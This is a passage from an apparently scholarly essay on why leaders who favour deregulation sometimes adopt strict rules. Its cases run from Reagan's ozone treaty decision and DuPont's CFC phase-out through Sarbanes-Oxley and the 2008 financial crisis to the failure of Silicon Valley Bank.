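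The Iran-Contra scandal fits the timing better. The administration had secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted money to rebels in Nicaragua, and Congress was holding televised hearings while the Cabinet argued about CFCs. The scandal weakened the administration's conservatives, lowered Reagan's popularity and forced out his chief of staff. His replacement in February 1987 was Baker, the former senator who had defended fixed deadlines in the Clean Air Act. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for an automatic cut, so a weakened president had little reason to fight for a milder one. The White House's *Stratospheric Ozone Decision Memorandum* (1987), the cover note to Reagan's instructions, reminded him that Congress, environmental groups and other countries would be watching closely. One objection to this explanation is that Reagan could have satisfied most of those watching by backing the second cut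 with a vote attached. Another is that the White House made no effort to win credit for the stricter choice.

These influences could easily have worked together. The economists made it respectable for a conservative to support the treaty and removed the objection that it would cost too much. Shultz and Whitehead then supplied the reason for accepting the automatic cut, at a moment when its opponents were weak. If the influences did combine this way, Reagan probably needed the analysis to be comfortable with his decision, but it was not enough to produce that decision. The evidence doesn't rule out that he would have followed Shultz without any analysis.

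Some of the missing evidence may be in files that historians have used little. The Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone* (2025), a guide to its holdings, lists minutes of the 18 June meeting, the president's briefing papers for that day and DeCanio's own files on ozone. The minutes could show whether Reagan heard the 100-to-1 ratio and how he responded, and DeCanio's files may give the discount rate. These records are less likely to show what Shultz told Reagan privately in the following days. The economic evidence Reagan had when he decided was a preliminary estimate that his advisers had reduced to a paragraph. The EPA did not finish its full study, *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), until August 1988, more than a year later.

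## Why regulated companies changed sides

The Cabinet members who resisted a CFC treaty in 1987 got little help from the companies that made the chemicals. The main American industry group had accepted international limits in September 1986, and DuPont, the world's largest producer, endorsed them the same month.

A leader who favours business and backs a strict rule mainly faces quarrels with supporters and warnings about lost jobs. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), a DuPont spokesman estimated in 1975 that industries connected with CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. Opponents of regulation could quote such figures as long as DuPont stood behind them. The company's endorsement of limits also carried technical information, because a manufacturer that predicts substitutes within five years will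 have to supply them, while an EPA official who predicts the same is guessing about other people's factories.

DuPont's support was limited, since it thought the science justified a cap on CFCs but no immediate reduction. Company support therefore helps explain why Reagan's officials found a treaty acceptable, but not why he chose the strictest version.

### DuPont from denial to phase-out

DuPont sold CFCs as Freon. In the mid-1970s it owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. After Molina and Rowland published their theory, DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into university research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. The company also promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. But *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, cites a 1975 trade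 magazine in which the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale".

Consumers turned against CFC sprays before the research was finished. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. A federal ban in 1978 ended most of what remained of the American market for CFC aerosols, while European governments let their producers continue. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market and were left with more factories than they needed.

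In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses, and DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The Alliance soon had little to lobby against, because Reagan's appointees did not want new limits and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, but it now stopped funding them. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, said the substitutes could never compete because they cost more, but this was true only while the law allowed CFCs, as DuPont was lobbying for it to do.

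DuPont reconsidered after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. CFC use was growing again, in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the standard atmospheric models with growing production and found significant ozone loss in almost every case. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise further. The Alliance announced its change of position first, and DuPont followed in late September with a statement supporting a treaty to limit emissions worldwide. DuPont still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, and it estimated that substitutes could reach the market in volume in about five years, given the right incentives.

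DuPont continued to resist anything faster. In 1987 it told Congress that there was no crisis "that demands unilateral regulation", and it wanted 20 to 30 years for a transition that the EPA hoped to finish in ten. On 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone had already thinned over the populated northern hemisphere, by up to 6 percent in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

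The announcement came nine months after Reagan's decision and six months after governments signed the treaty, so only the 1986 change could have influenced him.

### Four causes, and when each applied

DuPont expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. Making them took difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few rivals could follow. Buyers would probably pay because the coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. If a company sells 100 tonnes of an old chemical at $1,000 a tonne with a 5 percent profit margin, it earns $5,000. If it sells only 50 tonnes of a substitute at $5,000 a tonne with a 15 percent margin, it earns $37,500. The quantities and margins are invented, but the example shows why a company might welcome a smaller market. The company would need the rule, though, because buyers would have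 little reason to pay $5,000 while the old chemical was on sale.

DuPont's spending fits this account. The company revived its research in 1986 and, once the treaty had made a market likely, put more than $30 million into it in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Some critics, including a former head of the UN Environment Programme, have pointed instead to the expiry of CFC patents. DuPont officials denied that patents had any influence, and the dates support them, since the original compounds went back to around 1930 and any patents on them had lapsed decades before 1986.

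CFCs had become a low-profit business. Overcapacity kept their inflation-adjusted price flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give large customers steep discounts. DuPont therefore had little to lose by giving up CFCs. Low profits help explain which companies change sides, but not when they do so, because DuPont's margins had been thin since the late 1970s.

The threat of stricter American rules explains the timing better. The Clean Air Act's 1977 section on ozone required the EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The agency's 1980 proposal had not led to a rule, so in 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that specialises in lawsuits, sued to force a decision. A court timetable then obliged the EPA to decide by late 1987. Senators had written citizen suits into the Act to create this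 kind of pressure, and it worked under a president who did not want to regulate. By 1986, Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. DuPont had already seen the effects of a ban that only American producers faced in the 1970s.

Reputation mattered more to DuPont in 1988 than in 1986. Before the phase-out announcement, Malloy, a DuPont vice president, argued that competitors would publicly abandon CFCs if DuPont did not, and he wanted his company to get most of the credit. DuPont did get most of it, and later used the decision as its main example of corporate environmentalism. In 1986, however, the company had waited for the Alliance to speak first, which it probably would not have done if it had been seeking praise.

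DuPont's history helps to separate these causes. In 1981 it already had low CFC profits and a head start on substitutes, yet it stopped the research and lobbied against rules. By 1986 the scientific evidence looked more worrying, and the government might have to act whatever the president preferred. Profit from substitutes then made a treaty attractive, but DuPont began to pursue that profit only once avoiding regulation no longer seemed possible.

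Comparison with European producers supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the treaty's trade terms for the United States, thought the British company ICI opposed strict limits because it did not yet have substitutes. But ICI also faced no court case at home and still had its aerosol customers, so its resistance does not show which of these differences mattered most.

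### Conscience, profit and strategy

DuPont's managers explained the decision more simply, saying they had followed the science. One of them, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody mentioned money during the week in March 1988 when they decided on the phase-out. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the managers had little left to discuss, because DuPont had staked its future on substitutes two years earlier. On this view, the decision could have been commercial even if Bedsole was telling the truth.

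Falkner also doubts that the science alone explains why companies changed sides. The March 1988 report did not prescribe any policy, and most industries that used CFCs kept defending the treaty's 50 percent cut. In Falkner's account, DuPont saw where the science and the politics were heading and endorsed a total phase-out so it could help design an "orderly" one. He gives more weight than Maxwell and Briscoe do to the power companies had because governments relied on them for the technology. He also argues that Greenpeace's campaign against the German producer Hoechst can't by itself explain that company's change. Hoechst chose to phase out CFCs before the campaign peaked, and CFCs made up only 0.5 percent of its sales.

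DuPont's behaviour when science and profit conflicted is a fairer test of its motives. Some of its substitutes for CFCs, the HCFCs, also damaged ozone, though much less. In 1990, when environmental groups wanted to ban many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace them soon. Its argument was reasonable, since without HCFCs some users might have kept buying CFCs for longer. But a year later it urged the EPA to speed up the end of CFCs, which would bring forward sales of its substitutes, and George H. W. Bush then moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. DuPont's scientists probably did change its managers' minds about the danger, but the rules the company supported closely followed its investments, with stricter limits on the CFCs it was abandoning and looser ones on the HCFCs it was starting to sell.

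### Trade with countries outside the treaty

DuPont's support also depended on American negotiators ensuring that the treaty gave European producers no advantage. Governments did not always act independently of their companies' interests. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) recalled finding an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

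The main dispute was over what to limit. The European Community wanted to limit production, while the United States wanted to limit each country's net supply, which is production plus imports minus exports. Europe exported about 40 of every 100 tonnes it made and used the other 60. If the treaty halved production, European companies could stop exporting and sell the remaining 50 tonnes at home. European customers would lose only 10 tonnes, while foreign buyers would lose all 40. If the treaty halved net supply, European customers would get only 30 tonnes.

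In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), Reinstein said he and a European official, an old friend from steel negotiations, worked out the compromise over dinner and too much beer. The treaty would limit both production and net supply. Neither could propose this because each had instructions to hold firm, so they got a Swedish delegate to do it. The EPA objected to the end, but Reinstein pushed the deal through.

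A country that refused to join posed a different threat. If American refrigerators had to use dearer coolants, a manufacturer in a non-member country such as South Korea could keep using CFCs and undercut them. The treaty dealt with this in three stages:

- Members would stop trading in the chemicals themselves with countries outside the treaty.
- They would draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and restrict imports of those as well, starting about four years after the treaty took effect.
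- Within five years they would decide whether they could restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics.

World trade rules forbade discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevailed, so the negotiators exempted any non-member that could show equivalent limits. According to Reinstein, the exemption mattered only for Colombia.

Under these terms, a company in a member country no longer had to fear losing its home market to companies outside, and a country that stayed out risked losing access to the richest markets. Reinstein said that members never had to impose the restrictions because everybody joined. Their effect is hard to measure, because a ten-year grace period and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change also gave poorer countries reasons to join. But the clause immediately gave Reagan's officials an answer to the objection that American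 companies would bear the cost of a rule while foreign competitors ignored it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle had already described alliances of this kind. In the late 1970s he reviewed proposed regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a White House body, and expected companies to welcome his efforts to cut costs. Yandle (1983) recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that some instead feared he would get rid of expensive rules. He compared them to the bootleggers who supported American states' bans on Sunday alcohol sales because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day, while Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds.

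Sixteen years later, Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting regulation needs both moral and commercial supporters. The moral supporters give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the commercial supporters supply money and lobbying. The commercial supporters care most about the details. For example, bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not one on drinking it.

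In the ozone debate, environmental groups and many scientists were the Baptists, and DuPont was the bootlegger. Maxwell and Briscoe call this a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Unlike a real bootlegger, DuPont supported the alliance openly, which helped Reagan, who had many friends in business. A deregulatory leader still needs a public reason that suits his own supporters. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who served in several administrations, concludes that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly from one administration to the next. Reagan's officials spoke of insurance and of benefits that outweighed the costs, arguments that Greenpeace would not have put first.

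Yandle's idea fits almost any rule after the fact, because nearly every rule helps some company. He conceded as much when he wrote of bootleggers and Baptists that "They are everywhere." The idea is more useful for predicting the details of a rule, though the ozone case gives it mixed support there. The 1987 treaty, which DuPont helped bring about, left HCFCs alone, as the company wanted. But DuPont couldn't control the rules that followed. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute.

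### One rule instead of fifty

American carmakers had faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when states played the role that foreign countries later played for DuPont. California passed a law on crankcase fumes in 1961 and one on exhaust in 1963. At a Senate hearing in 1964, Edmund Muskie got an industry representative to admit that the companies could meet California's limits. When he asked what harm it would do to clean up cars in the other 49 states, he was told it might be an economic burden.

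By 1965 the carmakers had decided that one federal standard would be easier to deal with than 50 state ones. An assistant secretary in Lyndon Johnson's administration made their case, testifying that if you were a carmaker facing different rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania, you "would go out of your mind". Congress let the government set national emission limits, and the first ones, for 1968 models, copied California's limits for 1967.

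The 1965 law did not stop states from adding their own standards, and several were preparing to do so. In 1967 the carmakers asked Congress for pre-emption, a national rule that displaces state rules, and got most of it. Under the compromise described in the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*, only California, which had started first and had the worst smog, could set its own limits for new cars. Michigan's John Dingell tried to remove the exception, but the House voted 152 to 58 to keep it. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, provided they copied them exactly, so carmakers never had to build for more than two sets of rules.

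Pre-emption has an obvious appeal for deregulatory leaders, though Johnson was not one, because they can present a new national standard as the removal of fifty others. Companies will agree to it only if state rules are a real threat, because otherwise they would do better with no rule at all. The states and their voters may lose if the national rule is weak. *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, called the 1967 clause "misguided" for restricting the states when the problem was urgent.

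Carmakers also took a risk by moving emissions decisions to the federal government. Three years later Congress passed a law, which Nixon signed reluctantly, requiring a 90 percent cut in exhaust pollution. The companies could not avoid it by selling in states with looser rules.

### Protection for incumbents

Yandle and other critics object that rules companies help to write will protect those companies from competition. Such rules often set stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, which raises costs for new competitors. Yandle's favourite example is a 1977 requirement that new coal-fired power stations install costly equipment to remove sulphur, even if they burned clean coal. It benefited producers of dirty eastern coal and environmental groups who wanted a strict law, at the expense of electricity customers and western mines.

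One version of this objection is the theory that older states used the Clean Air Act to hold back less developed ones. Johnston adds that industry and workers in the polluted states joined environmentalists in supporting the law, and that the rules preserving air quality in places with clean air protected those industries and workers most directly.

The ozone treaty also favoured large producers. Companies in poorer countries lacked the money and skill to make the substitutes, and in 1990 governments rejected a proposal to make the technology's owners license it. Falkner describes how American safety rules and refrigerator makers' commitment to DuPont's type of chemical kept out a German design cooled by hydrocarbons such as propane. The German design did not damage ozone or need a patented coolant. The chemicals used instead are strong greenhouse gases.

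The ozone layer is recovering, so these costs don't show that the treaty was a mistake, but they do suggest looking at how a rule is written. The treaty capped the total amount of each chemical and left users free to choose alternatives, and many chose ones DuPont did not sell. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons. Electronics companies, which had called the solvent CFC-113 essential, learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to skip the cleaning, and world use of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. DuPont had expected to supply that market, and the solvent had been the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

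## Financial crises and rules adopted to restore confidence

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs once it expected its competitors to face them too. The Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, probably had a different reason for supporting a strict bill on company accounts in July 2002. Several big companies had faked their accounts, and investors had begun to doubt the others. George W. Bush, who came to office favouring lighter regulation, signed the bill that month.

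A leader who believes in free markets can defend a law meant to restore investors' confidence as a way to save those markets. If investors stop trusting a market, they leave it, and companies can no longer raise money there. The alternative to the law is then a much smaller market, or none.

### How a rule can protect a market

Suppose a share in an honest company is worth $100, a share in a company with faked accounts is worth nothing, and investors can't tell the two apart. If they think one company in 20 is cheating, they will pay $95 for any share. After a few scandals they may think it is one in four, and the price falls to $75. Some honest companies then raise money elsewhere rather than sell shares at that price. The cheats stay, so they make up more of the market, and the price falls again. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, with used cars as his example.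 A rule that catches cheats raises the price, so honest companies may gain from it even after paying to comply.

Bush made this case repeatedly. In a June 2002 radio address, he called confidence "the cornerstone of our economic system" (Bush, 2002). When he signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, he promised executives who followed the rules that it would lift "the shadow of suspicion" from their companies (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, *Remarks on Signing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, 2002).

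A bank can lose its depositors' confidence without any fraud. It makes loans that last for years but must repay its depositors whenever they ask. If depositors expect others to withdraw, they will hurry to withdraw first, and even a bank with good loans can fail. A government can stop the panic by guaranteeing the deposits. It then has a reason to limit the bank's risks, since a bank that expects a rescue can gamble with public money.

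Concern about the market does not always justify a new rule. Share prices may be falling because companies really are worth less, and the prospect of a rule may itself frighten investors. American officials used the second argument to stop the regulation of derivatives in 1998.

### Engineered products that fail together

Awrey and Judge (2020) argue in *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* that modern finance is fast-moving, extremely complex and full of unknowns, while regulators work slowly and overestimate how well they understand it. Some financial products are engineered as deliberately as chemicals or aircraft, and a design fault can affect every firm that bought them.

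Securitised home loans are the best example. A firm buys thousands of loans, pools them and sells investors the right to the repayments. It usually divides the pool into slices. Holders of the bottom slice take the first losses, and holders of the top slice lose money only if many borrowers default. If a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default, the top slice might lose money only if more than 20 default. The chance of that is about 1 in 50 million if the defaults are independent.

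Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that house prices fall across the whole country. If they do, each borrower's chance of default is 30 percent; otherwise it is about 2.2 percent. The average risk of each loan is still 5 percent, but the top slice now has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of a loss. These numbers are invented, but many buyers of real securities in the 2000s made a similar mistake by assuming that house prices would not fall everywhere at once.

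Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. In one type, the credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other promises compensation if a particular borrower defaults. It works like insurance, but sellers did not have to hold reserves as insurers do. The insurance group AIG sold this protection on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, and in September 2008 it needed an emergency loan of $85 billion from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

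In his televised *Address to the Nation on the National Economy*, Bush (2008) explained how the failures spread. Borrowers defaulted, and securities based on their loans became so unreliable that nobody would trade them. Investment banks such as Lehman Brothers could not sell what they owned to meet their debts, and other banks began to hoard cash, so lending dried up. Unlike a reactor, a bank can fail because people expect it to.

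### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy trading company in Texas, used partnerships to keep debts out of its accounts. It admitted in the autumn of 2001 that it had overstated its profits, and went bankrupt that December. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services, and so had a reason not to upset Enron's managers.

Bush's first response was modest. PBS (2002) reported that his budget early that year called for fewer fraud investigators at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. On 7 March he announced a plan addressed to the SEC instead of Congress. In *Remarks at the Presentation of the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Awards*, Bush (2002) proposed that chief executives vouch personally for their companies' accounts and return bonuses based on grossly inaccurate ones, and that an independent board discipline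 accountants. He wanted to avoid "a rush of new lawsuits".

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005), by a Yale law professor critical of the act, gives the fullest account of what happened in Congress. In April 2002 the Republican House passed a bill, 334 to 90, that left most details of the new accounting board to the SEC. Accountants supported the bill. It omitted some of Bush's own proposals, and the House voted down a Democratic amendment that would have added them.

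Democrats controlled the Senate by one vote, and Paul Sarbanes, who chaired its banking committee, wanted a much stricter bill. Republicans on the committee proposed more than a hundred amendments. In June Sarbanes won over Michael Enzi, the only accountant in the Senate, by allowing up to two accountants on the board. The committee then approved the bill 17 to 4. Even then, the majority leader, Tom Daschle, hoped only for a vote sometime after the August recess. Opponents thought the Enron scandal would no longer push Congress to act.

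In late June WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted that it had hidden $3.8 billion of costs. Daschle moved the vote to July. By 23 July the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, had lost more than a third of its value in a year. In floor debate, senators cited the falling market as a reason to act. Romano also cites a count showing that the main evening news programmes ran 471 stories about business scandals between January and July 2002, up from 52 in the same months of 2001.

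On 9 July, in *Remarks on Corporate Responsibility in New York City* (2002), Bush told a Wall Street audience that self-regulation was important, "but it's not enough". He asked for longer prison sentences and an extra $100 million for the SEC, urged the Senate to act quickly, and challenged company boards to stop lending to their executives. Three days later Senator Charles Schumer cited the challenge to boards and proposed banning such loans, and the Senate agreed without debate. Democrats had been pointing out that Bush had borrowed from an oil company when he was on its board, and Romano wonders whether he challenged the boards to protect himself.

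The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0 on 15 July. Republicans who disliked the bill voted for it because they expected to soften it in negotiations with the House. But WorldCom went bankrupt on 21 July, and the negotiators adopted the Senate's version almost unchanged. On 25 July the House approved the final text by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0.

| Subject | Bush's position, March to July 2002 | The Act |
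|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Chief executives vouch for them personally | Chief executives and chief financial officers certify them, with criminal penalties |
| Supervision of auditors | An independent board | An independent board whose powers Congress set out in detail |
| Consulting by auditors | Stricter SEC rules, such as a ban on auditors doing a client's internal audit | A ban on nine kinds of service |
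| Audit committees of company boards | Stock exchanges should require independent members | The law requires independent members |
| Loans to executives | Boards should end them | Generally illegal |
| Longest prison term for common types of fraud | 10 years, up from 5 | 20 years |

Disagreement among companies made it easier for Republicans to give way. The Chamber of Commerce, many of whose members are small firms, opposed the Senate bill, partly because compliance would cost small firms more in proportion to their size. The Business Roundtable's members could afford it better, and Romano suggests that they wanted to distance themselves from the companies caught cheating. Republicans also feared that Democrats would call them soft on corporate crime in the November elections.

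Bush probably signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act more because of pressure than because he was persuaded. CBS News' *Bush Signs Corporate Crackdown Bill* attributes his support for the tougher law to investors' anger and to fear of political fallout. However, he had proposed versions of several of its duties in March, so he did not object to the whole idea. About eight hours after the ceremony, the White House issued a statement on how it would interpret the Act, and lawmakers complained that Bush was already weakening it, according to News On 6's *Bush enacts law cracking down on corporate and accounting fraud* (2002). The *Statement on Signing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) interpreted the protection for employees who report fraud to Congress as applying only to investigations that the rules of either chamber authorise.

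It is doubtful that the Act restored confidence in the market, as Bush and Congress believed it would. Share prices rose after the negotiators finished their work, but by October the S&P 500 was back to about its July level. Romano concludes that prices were following the economy, and studies of how the market reacted to each stage of the bill give inconsistent results. In mid-July about a quarter of Americans told pollsters that the Senate bill would do a lot to reduce corporate wrongdoing. Just after Congress passed the Act, two-thirds expected it to have a major effect. In September about half expected it to make a real difference, though that poll worded its question differently.

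### The bank rescue and Greenspan's flaw

In September 2008 Bush asked Congress for up to $700 billion to buy securities that banks could not sell. He said in a televised address that his "natural instinct" was to oppose intervention and let badly run companies fail, but that the market was no longer functioning properly. The House rejected the plan on 29 September, with most Republicans voting against it, and the Dow Jones index fell 7 percent that day. Four days later the House passed a revised version and Bush signed it.

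Bush defended himself in a CNN interview that December, saying, "I've abandoned free-market principles to save the free-market system." The Reason Foundation's libertarian commentary *Why Bush Abandoned Free Market Principles* treated the remark as an admission of what free-market Republicans had been fighting for months.

The rescue mostly gave the banks money, though, so it was not a reversal on oversight. Bush said in the September address that there would be time to update financial regulation after the crisis. In New York on 13 November he called for credit default swaps to go through a central clearing house, which would show who owed what to whom, but he also said the crisis was not a failure of the free-market system. In the White House text of the speech, he called reform essential but described free markets and free people as the surest path to growth. His successor, Barack Obama,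 signed the main reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, was one of the most influential American opponents of financial regulation. On 23 October 2008 he told a House committee that he had relied on banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders and was in "shocked disbelief" that it had failed. When the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, asked whether his ideology had pushed him into bad decisions, Greenspan replied that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works, though he did not know how significant or permanent it was.

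Greenspan still thought that most derivatives worked well, and conceded only that credit default swaps had serious problems. But he accepted one rule, that firms securitising loans should have to keep a meaningful share of the resulting securities, so that they lose money if the loans are bad. Dodd-Frank later set that share at 5 percent for most such firms. His testimony is better evidence of a change of mind than anything Bush said in 2008, but by then Greenspan had been out of office for more than two years.

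### The refusal to regulate derivatives, 1998–2000

Greenspan had helped prevent such rules ten years earlier. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked in a published paper whether derivatives that banks traded privately needed more regulation. The same day Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt publicly objected.

They argued that merely asking the question could damage the market. American law generally required futures contracts, agreements to trade at a set price on a later date, to go through an exchange. If the commission decided that swaps were futures contracts, the losing party to a private swap might claim the deal was illegal and refuse to pay. Banks also warned that the business would move to London. Because the market was calm, Born's proposal looked like the main threat to it, so fear for the market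 worked against her.

In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after making very large bets with derivatives and borrowed money. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 banks and brokers to put $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent a chain of failures. Even so, in October Congress barred Brooksley Born's Commodity Futures Trading Commission from writing new rules on swaps for about six months. Born left office in 1999. In December 2000 President Clinton signed a law that kept most privately traded derivatives outside the commission's control. The face value of privately traded derivatives, which is far larger than the amount of money at risk, rose from about $80 trillion at the end of 1998 to more than $670 trillion in mid-2008.

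The 1998 rescue of Long-Term Capital Management may have been too successful to prompt a new rule. The fund's losses fell on wealthy investors and large banks, and share prices reached a new high by late November. Born also had questions about derivatives but no finished proposal. Levitt, who had opposed her, spent 1999 and 2000 trying to stop auditors from selling consulting services to their clients, but accountants and Congress blocked much of his plan. His proposals were therefore ready when Enron failed, and Sarbanes and other Democrats took much of their bill from him and his former chief accountant.

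Clinton was not generally a deregulatory leader, so the episode is a less direct comparison than a refusal by Bush would be. Reagan's response to the crash of October 1987 is a closer comparison. The crash was the largest one-day fall in the market's history, but Congress did not greatly increase regulation afterwards. The SEC wanted control of derivatives based on shares, and the congressional committees that oversaw the rival commission defended its jurisdiction. Romano notes that no corporate scandal accompanied the crash, as one did in 2002.

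### Three centuries of crashes

In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), the legal historian Stuart Banner looked at three centuries of English and American history for the causes of new securities rules. Lawyers were then debating whether computers would change the regulation of trading, and Banner doubted they would. Speculators had used fast stagecoaches, the telegraph and the telephone as soon as each was available, and none of these technologies had led to a burst of new rules.

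Market crashes have often prompted lawmakers to consider new securities rules. Parliament considered rules for the English securities market in the 1720s, 1733–34, 1746, 1756, 1771 and 1773, each time during or soon after a long fall in prices. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792, the year of a crash there, and Congress passed the federal securities laws a few years after the crash of 1929.

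Banner argues that the public has always half believed that trading shares is a form of gambling or cheating. While prices rise, too many people are making money to want restrictions, but when prices fall, people who had defended the market join its critics. In his account, public attention to the scandals of 2002 explains only part of the support for a rule, because two years of losses had already weakened the opposition when WorldCom's fraud came to light.

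He calls his finding a general trend with exceptions. His method also has a gap, because he starts mostly from the rules and looks back for a crash. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* is a broader test, covering more than 2,000 episodes of scandal in 26 countries over two centuries. Scandals tended to come before new regulation, but new regulation also tended to come before further scandals, perhaps because explicit rules make more conduct count as scandalous. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes the pattern, at least for seven major American laws passed between 1913 and 2020.

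### Coffee and Romano on what happens next

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Columbia law professor John Coffee argues that reforms adopted after crashes later weaken because banks usually dominate policy. Banks are few and well funded, while investors are numerous and scattered, and each has too little at stake to organise. In a crisis, politicians and campaigners can win enough attention to make organising investors worthwhile, and Congress passes a law. When attention fades, the banks regain their advantage. Regulators apply the law half-heartedly, enforcement slackens, and Congress eventually cuts parts of it. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Environmental law followed a similar course under Nixon, though in that case the president himself retreated once the issue no longer helped him politically.

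Coffee thinks the problem is worst for rules against systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure will bring down others. Fraud has obvious victims who want protection, but limits on banks' risks may reduce lending and jobs, so even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks.

Romano objects to the laws themselves, arguing that campaigners use a crisis to promote remedies they already favored, whether or not these fit the problem. Only 28 senators mentioned the rules on audit committees, executive loans or certification in the July 2002 debate, and nearly all did so in lists. Research available by then suggested that fully independent audit committees did not improve companies' performance, and that auditors who sold consulting did not do worse audits. Small companies' payments to outside directors rose from $7.25 to $9.76 per $1,000 of sales between 2001 and 2004,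 while large companies' payments rose by about 20 cents. Romano recommends making such rules optional, or having emergency laws expire after a few years unless Congress renews them.

Brown (2006), a supporter of the Act, concedes in *Criticizing the Critics* that Congress drafted it unevenly, but finds that company governance seemed to have improved. Brown also says the data could not yet settle whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Large frauds are rare, so studies of ordinary companies in ordinary years could easily miss the benefit of preventing one. This makes Romano's evidence on benefits weaker than her evidence on costs.

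Coffee and Romano make opposite predictions about how long crisis laws last. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano argues that these laws are very hard to repeal, so they accumulate with each crisis. If she is right, an expiry date would help Congress correct mistakes, but if Coffee is right, it would force a vote just when the banks had recovered their influence and the public had stopped paying attention.

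The Sarbanes-Oxley Act fits Romano's prediction better. Congress has exempted smaller companies from having an auditor check their internal controls, and newly listed ones for up to five years. But executives still certify their companies' accounts, and the accounting board survived a 2025 House attempt to abolish it and transfer its work to the SEC.

### From Dodd-Frank to Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank's rules for banks fit Coffee's prediction better. The 2010 Act required stricter supervision of every bank with assets above $50 billion, including regular stress tests, in which a bank calculates whether it would survive a severe recession. Coffee (2018) thought stress testing might have been the Act's most useful provision, and described almost all American policy since 2012 as movement towards deregulation.

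In May 2018 Donald Trump signed a law that raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter federal rules to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion, but in 2019 it loosened them for most banks of that size. Supporters argued that medium-sized banks could not endanger the whole system. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015.

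Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from about $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so the customers who held them had good reason to run. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed it on 10 March. Two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits, and those of Signature Bank in New York, for fear that the run would spread.

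The failure can't be blamed on the 2018 law alone. In an April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve criticised both the looser rules and less assertive supervision. It calculated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been short of easily sold assets by the end of 2022, which might have forced it to act sooner. But supervisors had already noticed many of the bank's problems and were slow to insist on changes. The Federal Reserve's main stress test for 2022 also assumed falling interest rates, so the bank might well have passed it.

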